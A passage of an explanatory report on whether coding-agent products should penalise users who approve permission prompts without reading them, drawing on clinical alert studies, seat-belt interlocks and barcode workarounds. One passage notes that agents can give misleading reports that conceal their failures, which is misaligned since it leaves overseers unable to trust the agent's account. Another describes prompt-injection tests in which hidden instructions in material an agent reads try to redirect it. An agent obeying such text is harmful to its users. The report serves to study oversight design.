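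A simple count of overrides would be a poor basis for restricting users. In the kidney data, 40 prescribers received almost half of the alerts, around 50 each, while the other 544 received about four each. Even if everyone had overridden alerts at the same rate, the first group would have had roughly a dozen times as many overrides per person. Some of them may simply have treated more patients with kidney disease.

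Using each person's override rate instead of a count would remove part of this unfairness, but perhaps not all of it. The 40 prescribers who got the most alerts also overrode a larger share of them, 90.5% compared with an average of 70% for the others. They may have been less careful, or the volume of alerts may have worn them down, which would fit Ancker's findings on reminders. A coding agent's heaviest users would be in the same position because they see the most prompts. A scheme that didn't account for this would restrict them first, partly for a habit the product had helped to create.

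Some health systems give clinicians information about their own practice and leave their access unchanged. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes a recent programme for treating children's respiratory infections at an urban health system. It combines interruptive alerts with staff education, site meetings and audit-and-feedback reports, which show clinicians a review of their past prescribing. The study tested how usable the alerts were, so it doesn't show what the reports achieved.

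Such reports concern the treatment patients received, which is closer to what the hospital cares about than the number of pop-ups a doctor closed. A coding product could similarly show the developer which of the commands she approved had changed or deleted data she hadn't meant to touch. That would give her something specific to correct, like the results shown to participants in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. She could also look at it when she wasn't in the middle of a migration.

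## Can a product tell neglect from a justified override?

A record of approvals can't reveal neglect when almost every prompt deserves approval. Suppose each of a coding agent's prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being for a dangerous command, and a perfect reviewer refuses only those commands. She has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of seeing none in 1,000 prompts. If that happens, she approves everything, and her record looks identical to that of someone who never reads a prompt.

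Most of the other perfect reviewers would refuse only one or two commands, for an approval rate of 99.9% or 99.8%. The share of perfect reviewers with no refusals falls to 5% only after about 3,000 prompts. The developer gets about 100 prompts on a busy afternoon, so she would need 30 such afternoons to reach 3,000. If she had been careless all along, she would have approved about three dangerous commands by then.

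A lower approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careful either. Someone who refuses one prompt in 20 at random still approves about 95% of the dangerous commands.

Approval rates should be more informative where reviewers often have reason to refuse, as they do with finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient in general.

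Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find fewer faults. Approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against better code as the explanation. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate.

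Yu and colleagues suggest that teams flag long runs of approvals for a second inspection. This is a reasonable use of the record because a second inspection burdens a careful reviewer very little. A strike would do her more harm, and more than a third of perfect reviewers would get one if the product penalised 1,000 approvals in a row.

### Signals of attention

Products can record other things besides the answer. Each signal below is evidence of attention, but each can be wrong in both directions.

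| Signal | What it measures | How it errs | How a user can imitate attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time between the prompt and the click | Flags a user who already knew the command; passes one who left the room | Wait before clicking |
| Opening the details | Whether the user asked to see more | Flags a user who read the command in another window; passes one who opened the panel and didn't read it | Open the panel and close it |
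| Gaze | Where the user's eyes point | Flags a user whose eyes the camera can't see; passes one who is daydreaming | Face the screen |
| Later corrections | Whether the user undid or repaired something she had approved | Flags a user whose approvals needed no repair; passes one who fixes only trivial things | Make small edits |
| Stated reason | Why the user says she went past the prompt | Flags a user who skips the question; passes one who picks a reason that isn't true | Pick the same plausible reason each time |
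| Planted test prompt | Whether the user refuses a command that looks dangerous | Flags a careful user who lacks the skill to spot it; passes one who happened to look up | Learn what the tests look like |

Short response times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, but a prompt may stay open for ten minutes because the user is at lunch. In Yu's study, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, while their comments dwindled. These times were measured from when the agent submitted the code, so the extra time was probably spent in a queue. Even a very short time can be misleading, as when the developer got a strike for approving a command she had written herself.

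Opening the details shows that a user wanted more information, but the details may not help her. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures. A user could read such a report closely and still approve an action she should have rejected.

Gaze is difficult to measure even for researchers who can replay the video. Mueller and colleagues report that in the month-long Autopilot study, trained annotators couldn't determine where the driver was looking in 11 of the 16 lockouts. A product that relied on gaze would often have no evidence for the events it penalised.

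Corrections can mislead because they may not last. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. According to the software's log, doctors had overridden 200 alerts and heeded 182. The researchers then checked the patients' records and also counted an override whenever a doctor issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent changes hadn't lasted. Some of the repeat prescriptions may have been sensible because the patient's condition had changed, but all of these alerts were logged as heeded.

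Asking users for a reason works better for some prompts than for others. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined alerts that intensive-care clinicians had dismissed as inaccurate. Reviewers agreed with the override for 40 of 48 allergy alerts and 21 of 30 dose alerts, but for none of 15 drug-interaction alerts. They counted an interaction override as wrong if the combination put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. The clinicians may have judged the risk acceptable for a patient under close observation and chosen "inaccurate warning" as the nearest option on the list.

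Combining signals helps less than expected because they are often wrong in the same cases. A developer who already knows what a command does will approve it quickly and also leave the details closed. If the product counts these as two separate signs of neglect, it will overstate the evidence.

A user can also pay little attention without being neglectful. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some stayed active in a conversation without thinking about its content, and the researchers found no single behavior that consistently indicated good or poor oversight. A user who skims a request to rename a scratch file may be making a sensible choice. To classify skimming as neglect, a product would need information about both the stakes and how closely the user read the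 request.

### Three planted tests

Planted test prompts solve the problem that dangerous commands are rare. The product's maker decides how often a user sees a dangerous-looking command and knows the right answer. The maker can then set a simple rule, such as restricting anyone who misses three tests in a row.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and missed 86.4%. If every user has this catch rate and each test is independent, the chance of missing the first three tests is 0.864³, or about 64%. For a user who catches 80% of tests, the chance is 0.8%. The table extends the calculation to other catch rates and to three consecutive misses anywhere in the first ten tests.

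| Share of tests the user catches | Chance of restriction after three tests | Chance of restriction within ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | over 99% |
| 13.6% | 64% | 99% |
| 17% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 13% | 51% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 5% |

Three tests separate very careful users from very careless ones quite well. But a product that keeps testing will eventually restrict careful users too. With one test a week, a user who passes 80% of tests has about a 28% chance of failing three in a row within a year.

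Users probably don't all have the same catch rate, and the more they differ, the more people the rule restricts. Suppose a tenth of users catch 80% of the tests and the rest catch about 6%, which gives the same average of 13.6%. The rule then restricts 74% of users after three tests. Nearly all of them are from the careless group, so the restrictions are better targeted than they would be if everyone had the same catch rate. With this average, the rule can restrict at most 86.4% of users, which happens if the same people always miss.

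Fatigue makes the result depend on when the tests arrive. Among Anthropic's testers, the average catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a long session. A user whose rate fell the same way would have a 57% chance of restriction if all three tests came early and 86% if all three came late. Two equally careful developers could get different results because one works longer sessions. If the product sent the three tests close together on a bad afternoon, the misses would no longer be independent, and the third would add little evidence to the first two.

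A rule that restricts 64% of ordinary users after three tests doesn't pick out unusually neglectful people. In most strikes, the user would indeed have missed a dangerous command, but the maker would mainly learn that people don't read its prompts. It could learn this by testing a sample of users once, without restricting anyone. Individual tests can identify neglectful users only when most people pass them.

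The maker also has to choose commands that nobody has a good reason to approve. A developer in a disposable copy of a database might rightly approve a command that deletes every table. She might also recognise the test, realise that nothing will run, and click through it. Either way, the product would record a miss even though she had read the prompt.

### How often strikes are false

In Mueller and colleagues' Autopilot study, the sensor often prompted drivers who were already complying. Among the first-stage alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, 52% (1,600 of 3,082) began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Among alerts that escalated further, the share was 67% (31 of 46).

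Some of these drivers were inattentive. Drivers looked at the road 62% of the time before alerts that escalated, compared with 77% before alerts that didn't. The 52% therefore measures how often the car was wrong about the driver's hands, and the share of alerts that went to attentive drivers may well be lower.

Tesla's escalating alerts protect many drivers from false strikes, because an attentive driver can clear the first alert by moving the wheel. A product that gives a strike for one fast click doesn't give users a chance to show they were paying attention.

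The share of false strikes also depends on how common neglect is. Suppose a two-second rule flags 90% of the approvals that users give without reading, and 10% of approvals by users who know what they are approving. If 20% of all approvals are careless, about 31% of the strikes are false. If only 5% are careless, about 68% are false. If the scheme made users more careful, a growing share of its strikes would therefore go to people who knew what they were approving.

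### When experts judge the overrides

Hospitals can check whether a clinician was justified in overriding an alert, because the patient's chart contains much of the information the clinician had. In a typical study, pharmacists and physicians agree on criteria for each type of alert and apply them to a sample of overrides. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the share of overrides that are appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

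The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* includes one study of intensive-care patients that compared five types of alert. For each type, the last column of the table gives the range across all the reviewed studies that reported a figure.

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate | Appropriate overrides across studies |
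|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12% to 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 0% to 84% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 83% to 100% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 14% to 57% |

Clinicians overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, but experts disagreed with one in eight of the kidney overrides and more than half of the dose overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference. The figures also range too widely for one hospital to use another's, because the software, the patients and the experts' criteria all vary. The 0% for drug interactions, for instance, comes from the 15 overrides in Rehr's study.

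In the intensive-care study, there were 16.5 definite or possible drug injuries for every 100 overrides the experts judged inappropriate, and 2.7 for every 100 they judged appropriate. This is a good reason to take the distinction seriously, though sicker patients may explain some of the gap.

But experts don't always agree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The review reports values of 0.79 to 0.97, but Park and colleagues got only 0.28 when three clinicians judged whether doctors had responded appropriately. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here, so the clinicians may have agreed more often than 0.28 suggests. Still, they had to settle some cases by discussion, even though they had the patient's age, laboratory results and history.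 A coding agent that knows only what the user clicked, and when, has much less information.

Even the people who override most often can be right most of the time. The study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Experts judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Suspending these clinicians for overriding too much would have penalised them mostly for defensible decisions. Still, 37 of the 62 had made at least three inappropriate overrides out of eight. Reviewers had to check the drugs and the charts to find those decisions, because the override rate alone wouldn't have identified them.

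### Suspecting the prompt or the user

Comparing a user's responses with those of colleagues who see the same prompt can help distinguish neglect from a justified override. If most users dismiss a prompt, its maker should first suspect that the prompt is flawed. If a few users dismiss prompts that others in the same position heed, the maker should suspect those users of neglect.

The Seoul study supports the first half of this rule. Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and reviewers found that 340 of the 355 overrides were justified. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. The researchers deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so these figures don't describe the whole system, but they show that users can be right to dismiss nearly every prompt when the prompts are poor.

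Some prompts fail because they appear at the wrong time or for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that was triggered by diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general list of problems, when it should have been based on the reason for admission. The alert also gave the nurse nothing to act on. Another alert, meant for hospital admissions, appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. It would have been wrong to give anyone a strike for closing these alerts.

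The alerts about older patients in the intensive-care study fit the second half of the rule. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of them, and experts disagreed with about six in seven of those overrides. The second figure is imprecise because there were few overrides, but it is what one would expect if the alerts were usually right and the clinicians who overrode them were usually wrong.

Users can be compared fairly only if they do similar work. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians saw alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts, while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. Patients and treatments differ between these specialties, so a family doctor who overrides half of her alerts may be typical of her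 colleagues, even though she looks reckless next to an emergency doctor. Because she knows more about the drugs, a kidney specialist might override dosing alerts that other doctors follow. In a coding product, someone who maintains databases all day will approve many more deletions than someone who designs web pages.

The rule is harder to apply when most users are careless. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a three-year study of kidney alerts in outpatient clinics, found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts. A maker following the rule would suspect the alerts and might switch them off. But when experts reviewed 289 of the overrides, they judged only 29.4% appropriate, so the advice was mostly good and prescribers were usually wrong to dismiss it. Similarly, most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

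A high dismissal rate should therefore lead the maker to investigate the prompt, but it doesn't show that users were right to dismiss it. The maker can have experts judge a random sample of dismissals, as the hospitals did, or insert test prompts whose correct answers it already knows. If most dismissals were justified, the prompt is appearing in the wrong cases. Neglect is widespread if most were unjustified, and the maker then has to find out why so many people ignore a correct warning.

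*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that false alarms can make overriding habitual. This may have happened to the Seoul doctors, who also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. In such a system, most dismissals can result from faulty prompts even while users neglect the few prompts that deserve attention.

Comparing users with one another wouldn't have exposed the problem with the kidney alerts. Experts found that 28.4% of the overrides by the 25 heaviest overriders were appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the other prescribers in the sample. If the clinics had suspended the heaviest overriders, they would have lost prescribers whose overrides were appropriate about as often as their colleagues'.

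## How do users get around restrictions?

A developer with two strikes can avoid a third without reading the next prompt. She might practise token compliance, giving the required response without doing the check, as drivers do when they nudge the wheel to clear an alert. She might switch the safeguard off, if the product allows it, or defeat the sensor by faking a sign of attention. She might also move the work to another product.

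| Response | What the developer does | What the maker's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Token compliance | Waits a few seconds, then approves without reading | Slower approvals that look more careful |
| Switching the safeguard off | Uses a setting that stops the prompts | Fewer prompts and fewer dismissals |
| Defeating the sensor | Makes the product register attention she isn't paying | Steady attention |
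| Moving to another product | Runs the same commands with a different agent | Less activity |

All four responses would reduce the number of dismissals the maker records, just as careful reading would. A maker that judged its restrictions by that number would mistake workarounds for better supervision.

### Switching off the prompts in Claude Code

Many Claude Code users had switched off some of its prompts before auto mode became the default. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. The share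 of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it is a poor measure of how much work went unreviewed. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is a better one.

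These users were avoiding prompts rather than penalties, through settings that Anthropic provides. Some will have had good reasons, such as working on a disposable machine where the agent could do no damage. But the figures show how readily people avoid a safeguard even when it only slows them down. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

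A penalty would give users another reason to switch the prompts off. In the invented scheme, the developer gets strikes only because she left the prompts on. A colleague who starts every session in bypass mode supervises the agent less, but gets no strikes because he never sees a prompt. A maker that penalised dismissals would also have to limit the bypass setting, or it would reward users for bypassing the prompts.

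Anthropic has partly closed this route without penalising anyone. In auto mode, the product ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier that reviews them. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but a user can still do this by changing modes or running the command herself.

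### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

From January 1972, American regulators required new cars without automatic crash protection to have a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. This was much harder to ignore than a prompt, but drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it, according to the Transportation Research Board's history of these devices, *Buckling Up* (2004).

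NHTSA then required an interlock on all 1974 models, starting in August 1973. The engine wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts. The driver had to sit down before buckling, so leaving the belt buckled beforehand no longer worked.

At first, the interlock greatly increased seat belt use. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models with buzzers and 23% in 1972 models with no reminder. In a separate NHTSA survey of 19 cities, belt use was 67% with the interlock and 28% with the buzzer. But the gain shrank as many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock.

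A company in North Carolina wrote to new car owners offering, for $4.98, a device that would override the interlock. One recipient complained to his congressman, who asked NHTSA to investigate. Schneider (1974) replied for the agency in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, calling such devices reprehensible but explaining that NHTSA's authority over a car ended when a customer bought it. The agency could stop a dealer from disconnecting the interlock as part of a sale, but it couldn't stop the owner from doing so afterwards.

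The company's sales letter cited a real fault in the interlock. The car could mistake an object on the passenger seat for a person, so a driver might have to buckle in a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries before the engine would start. False alarms like these give even people who are willing to wear a belt a reason to disable the system.

An earlier trial was misleading because it used rental cars. Drivers wore seat belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with only a reminder and 23% with neither, so the reminder looked almost as effective as the interlock. A study of privately owned cars found no significant effect from the reminder buzzer. People are less likely to tamper with a car rented for a few days than with their own, and a third of the trial's drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own car. An AI company could make the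 same mistake if it tested a restriction on paid testers, who have little reason to change the settings or look for another tool.

Other drivers complained to Congress. Time's *SAFETY* reported that the House, impressed by the volume and anger of constituents' mail, voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) became law in October 1974, about 14 months after the mandate took effect. It prohibited federal safety standards from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for longer than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by government.

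A chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the seat-belt interlock but barely increased belt use. At Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers leaving in rental cars with the chime wore belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The law passed in reaction to the interlock also kept NHTSA from requiring longer audible reminders, a milder safeguard, until 2012, nearly four decades later.

Workarounds don't seem to have erased all of the gain in seat belt use in cars that already had the interlock. Automotive Fleet reported that a later NHTSA survey found unusually high belt use in 1974 and 1975 models. The agency attributed this to the interlocks, although owners had disconnected many of them. Political opposition may have harmed the interlock policy more than workarounds did.

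### Persistent belt reminders

More recent research suggests that a reminder can work as well as an interlock if it is persistent enough. In *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019), 49 people who didn't always wear a seat belt, and had recently been cited for not wearing one, drove two different cars for a week each. Compared with three brief periods of chiming, a 90-second reminder increased belt use by 30%, and one that continued until the driver buckled up increased it by 34%. An interlock that limited the car to 15 mph increased it by 33%, but more people found a way around it.

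Only 16 people tried the interlock and another 16 tried the reminder that never stopped, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. Still, Kidd plausibly argues in IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) that many people forget to buckle up and a persistent reminder is enough for them, while people who strongly dislike belts can defeat an interlock by sitting on the buckled belt or fastening it behind them.

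The interlock also gave false alarms, the same problem that had led to complaints about bowling balls 45 years earlier. Two participants said the car suddenly slowed down because it had mistaken groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger. Another two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

American regulators are slowly coming to rely on longer seat belt reminders. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) gives carmakers until September 2028 to fit stronger warnings, including a front-seat alarm that sounds for at least 30 seconds if the occupant stays unbelted.

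The same division between forgetful and determined people probably exists among users of AI products. Some of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed didn't notice their lapses, and a more insistent prompt might help them. But a driver can fasten a seat belt in a second, and the reminder then stays silent for the rest of the trip. The developer would have to read each new command, and her coding agent has no equivalent of the buckle for detecting whether she has.

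### Bar codes in hospitals

Hospital workarounds are useful to study because most of the people who use them want the safeguard to work. In many hospitals, a nurse scans a bar code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it, and the software checks both against the doctor's order. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and examined records across five hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround.

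Nurses can't easily switch products, but they used the other three responses. When a high-risk drug required a second nurse's confirmation, the second nurse sometimes gave it without reviewing the drug, which is token compliance. Some staff turned off the device's audible alarms. Others defeated the sensor by sticking copies of patients' bar codes to carts, doorjambs or the scanner itself. Scanning the right copy produces a perfect record even if the wrong patient is in the bed.

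Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 causes, most of them practical. Labels were crinkled or smudged, batteries ran out, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. A nurse might also skip scanning a wristband to avoid waking a patient. In logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded giving.

Direct observation suggests that workarounds are much more common than those logs show. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses, who didn't know exactly what the observers were recording, used at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hospitals were different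 and the observers counted many departures from procedure that a log wouldn't record as overrides.

Workload had the strongest link to workarounds in the Dutch study. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with at least six patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). If nurses used workarounds half the time on the quieter shifts, they would use them about 85% of the time on the busier ones. Workarounds were also more common in the evening, but a nurse's experience made no significant difference. A hospital that gave strikes for workarounds would therefore penalise many nurses for working on understaffed wards.

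Penalties might also create more workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies, eight of which described workarounds as responses to obstacles in the system. These obstacles included too few scanners, servers that locked staff out while they were recording a dose, and the practice of comparing and reporting how well individual nurses and units used the system. Counting strikes against users is a similar kind of comparison, but it also leads to a penalty.

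### Unapproved AI tools at work

Unlike the nurses, the developer can open another company's agent in minutes. Many employees already use AI tools that their employers haven't approved, although estimates vary with the question asked. In a PagerDuty survey covered by TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* in June 2026, 66% of office workers said they had worked with AI tools they thought their employer didn't permit. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, reported in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% used tools they had found for themselves, which some employers may allow. In Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), 27% of government professionals reported using unsanctioned tools.

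People often use unapproved AI tools because their employer provides no approved ones, or none worth using. In the May survey, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal tools for work. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools commonly fall short of what employees need.

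But people also use unapproved tools when their employer is permissive. In a 2025 survey of 5,200 knowledge workers by the password-manager company 1Password, 73% said their employer encouraged them to experiment with AI, yet 27% had used unapproved tools. They mainly cited convenience and productivity, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. So lifting restrictions would reduce the use of unapproved tools but probably not end it.

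These surveys concern employers' rules about which tools staff may use, so they don't show what people do when a product suspends them for inattention. But one result suggests that some might turn to unapproved tools. *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (TechIntelPro, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog, in which 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if there was no approved option, and 60% would accept security risks to work faster or meet deadlines. A three-day suspension would leave the developer with no approved agent and a migration to finish.

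### When leaving cancels the gain

Restrictions reduce harm overall only if the improvement among users who stay outweighs the added risk from those who leave. That depends heavily on how much protection users lose by leaving.

Suppose a coding agent relies entirely on approval prompts, and its users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. The maker then restricts inattentive users. Those who stay catch 30%, and the rest move to a tool that checks nothing. If 20 of every 100 users leave, the remaining 80 catch 24% of the whole group's dangerous commands, which is still more than 13.6%. The gain disappears when the share of users who leave reaches 1 − *b*/*a*, or about 55% in this example, where *b* is the share of dangerous commands caught before the restrictions and *a* is the share caught afterwards among users who stay.

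The result is very different if the product also has a classifier like the one in Anthropic's experiment. Together, the classifier and the testers caught 89.6% of the commands in that study, but testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through. If restrictions led users to catch 30% of those 116, the share caught overall would rise to only 92.3%. Anyone who left the product would lose the classifier as well as the prompts.

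| | Prompts only | Prompts and a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught before restrictions | 13.6% | 89.6% |
| Dangerous commands caught among users who stay | 30% | 92.3% |
| Share of users whose departure cancels the gain | 55% | 3% |

The better a product's automatic checks are, the more important it is for its maker to avoid driving users away. Restrictions make the most sense when users are the only safeguard, but that is also when they lose the least by leaving.

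These figures assume that users who leave are typical and do the same work elsewhere. If the least attentive users leave a product that has only prompts, little protection is lost because they were hardly reading the prompts. If the users who stay comply only for show, they catch no more problems than before, and anyone who leaves for an unchecked tool makes the overall result worse.

A user who leaves may also end up somewhere safer, since a tool that asks for approval less often can still protect her well. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran tests for Anthropic in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, and the tests covered only one kind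 of danger. But the gap is large enough that the risk of leaving could depend more on which agent the user chooses than on how often it asks for approval.

For AI products, nobody has measured how much more carefully people read prompts after a restriction, what share of restricted users leave, or how often those who leave cause harm with their new tools. The maker could use planted test prompts to measure how carefully people read, but it would have trouble tracking what they do after they leave. If the developer stops using its agent for three days, the maker can't tell from its records whether she is moving the customer data by hand or using a tool that never asks for her approval.

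## When is a product entitled to restrict a user?

Even if a restriction made people read their prompts, the company imposing it would still need a good reason to override adults who don't want it. The usual starting point is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. It allows society to use force or penalties against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Her own good isn't a sufficient reason, though others may advise her, argue with her or plead with her.

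Mill wrote about law and public opinion, not the terms on which companies offer software. He also thought people were free to avoid anyone whose conduct they disliked, and a vendor could argue that suspending a user is just refusing to deal with a customer. That defence is reasonable for a product with many substitutes, but weaker when an employer has approved only one agent or the customer has already paid, because the vendor then controls something the user can't easily replace.

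### Soft and hard paternalism

Restricting someone for her own good is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyses it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because whoever interferes believes it will benefit her. Institutions can do this as well as states, so a company's policy can be paternalistic.

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child or is too excited or absorbed to think properly. A developer concentrating on a database migration might be absorbed in this sense.

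The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism. He accepted interference with a choice that isn't "voluntary enough", as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A choice can fall short because the person has the facts wrong or hasn't thought carefully, and the standard is higher when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which would sometimes override even a competent adult's fully voluntary choice.

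A user who approves a command in half a second without knowing that it deletes her files hasn't chosen to lose them. A soft paternalist can support holding the command until she knows. If she still wants to go ahead, the product must let her. A three-day suspension is much harder to defend on these grounds, since it also stops commands she would have read and approved deliberately.

Some users decide in advance not to read prompts. Someone working on a disposable machine may know that a few commands could wipe it and still judge that catching them isn't worth the time it takes to read every prompt. She approves each command without reading it, but her decision to work that way is well informed, so a soft paternalist has to respect it.

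Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, allowed more interference than Feinberg did. He argued that rational people who know their own weaknesses would agree in advance to some restrictions, as a kind of insurance against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions. One such restriction is a cooling-off period, like the wait some couples face before a divorce. A product might similarly make a user wait a minute before permanently deleting her only copy of something. Dworkin also considered how much a restriction takes away. A seat belt hardly affects driving, but a ban on mountain climbing could remove something central to a person's life. A one-minute pause is more like the seat belt, while a suspension from a tool she uses all day is closer to the ban.

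Arneson thinks Feinberg's objections to hard paternalism fail. If the benefit to the person is enormous and the interference slight, he considers it fanatical to rule out interfering. But this argument doesn't justify a vendor suspending someone for risking replaceable files, because the benefit is small and the interference isn't slight.

### Three users

| User | Who bears the risk | What a company may do | Main limit |
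|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist sorting his own photographs | The hobbyist | Warn him, and pause before a permanent deletion | He may knowingly accept the risk |
| Developer moving customer records | Her employer and its customers | Restrict her access to those records | Blocking the dangerous command may be enough |
| Clinician using AI to treat a patient | The patient | Restrict the clinician if that makes the patient safer | Losing the tool may delay treatment |

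If the hobbyist loses his photographs, the loss is his. Mill conceded that a person's mistakes can upset the people close to him, but he didn't think this justified punishment unless the person had broken a specific duty or hurt someone identifiable. A vendor therefore has no good reason to suspend the hobbyist for clicking through prompts. It would have a good reason if the folder also held his sister's only copies of family pictures, or if the agent could send emails from his account.

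The developer has taken responsibility for other people's data. Mill wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Similarly, the developer's skimming of prompts concerns other people when she is working with customer records.

However, her fault is closer to an omission than to an act, because the agent proposed the bad command and she failed to stop it. Mill thought society could hold people answerable for failing to prevent harm, but only in clear and grave cases.

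Mill also came close to endorsing an escalating restriction. He thought the law could fairly penalise someone for getting drunk if a court had already convicted that person of violence while drunk, although it left other drinkers alone. But a developer with three strikes may have harmed nobody, and her strikes come from an automatic rule rather than a court that has examined the evidence.

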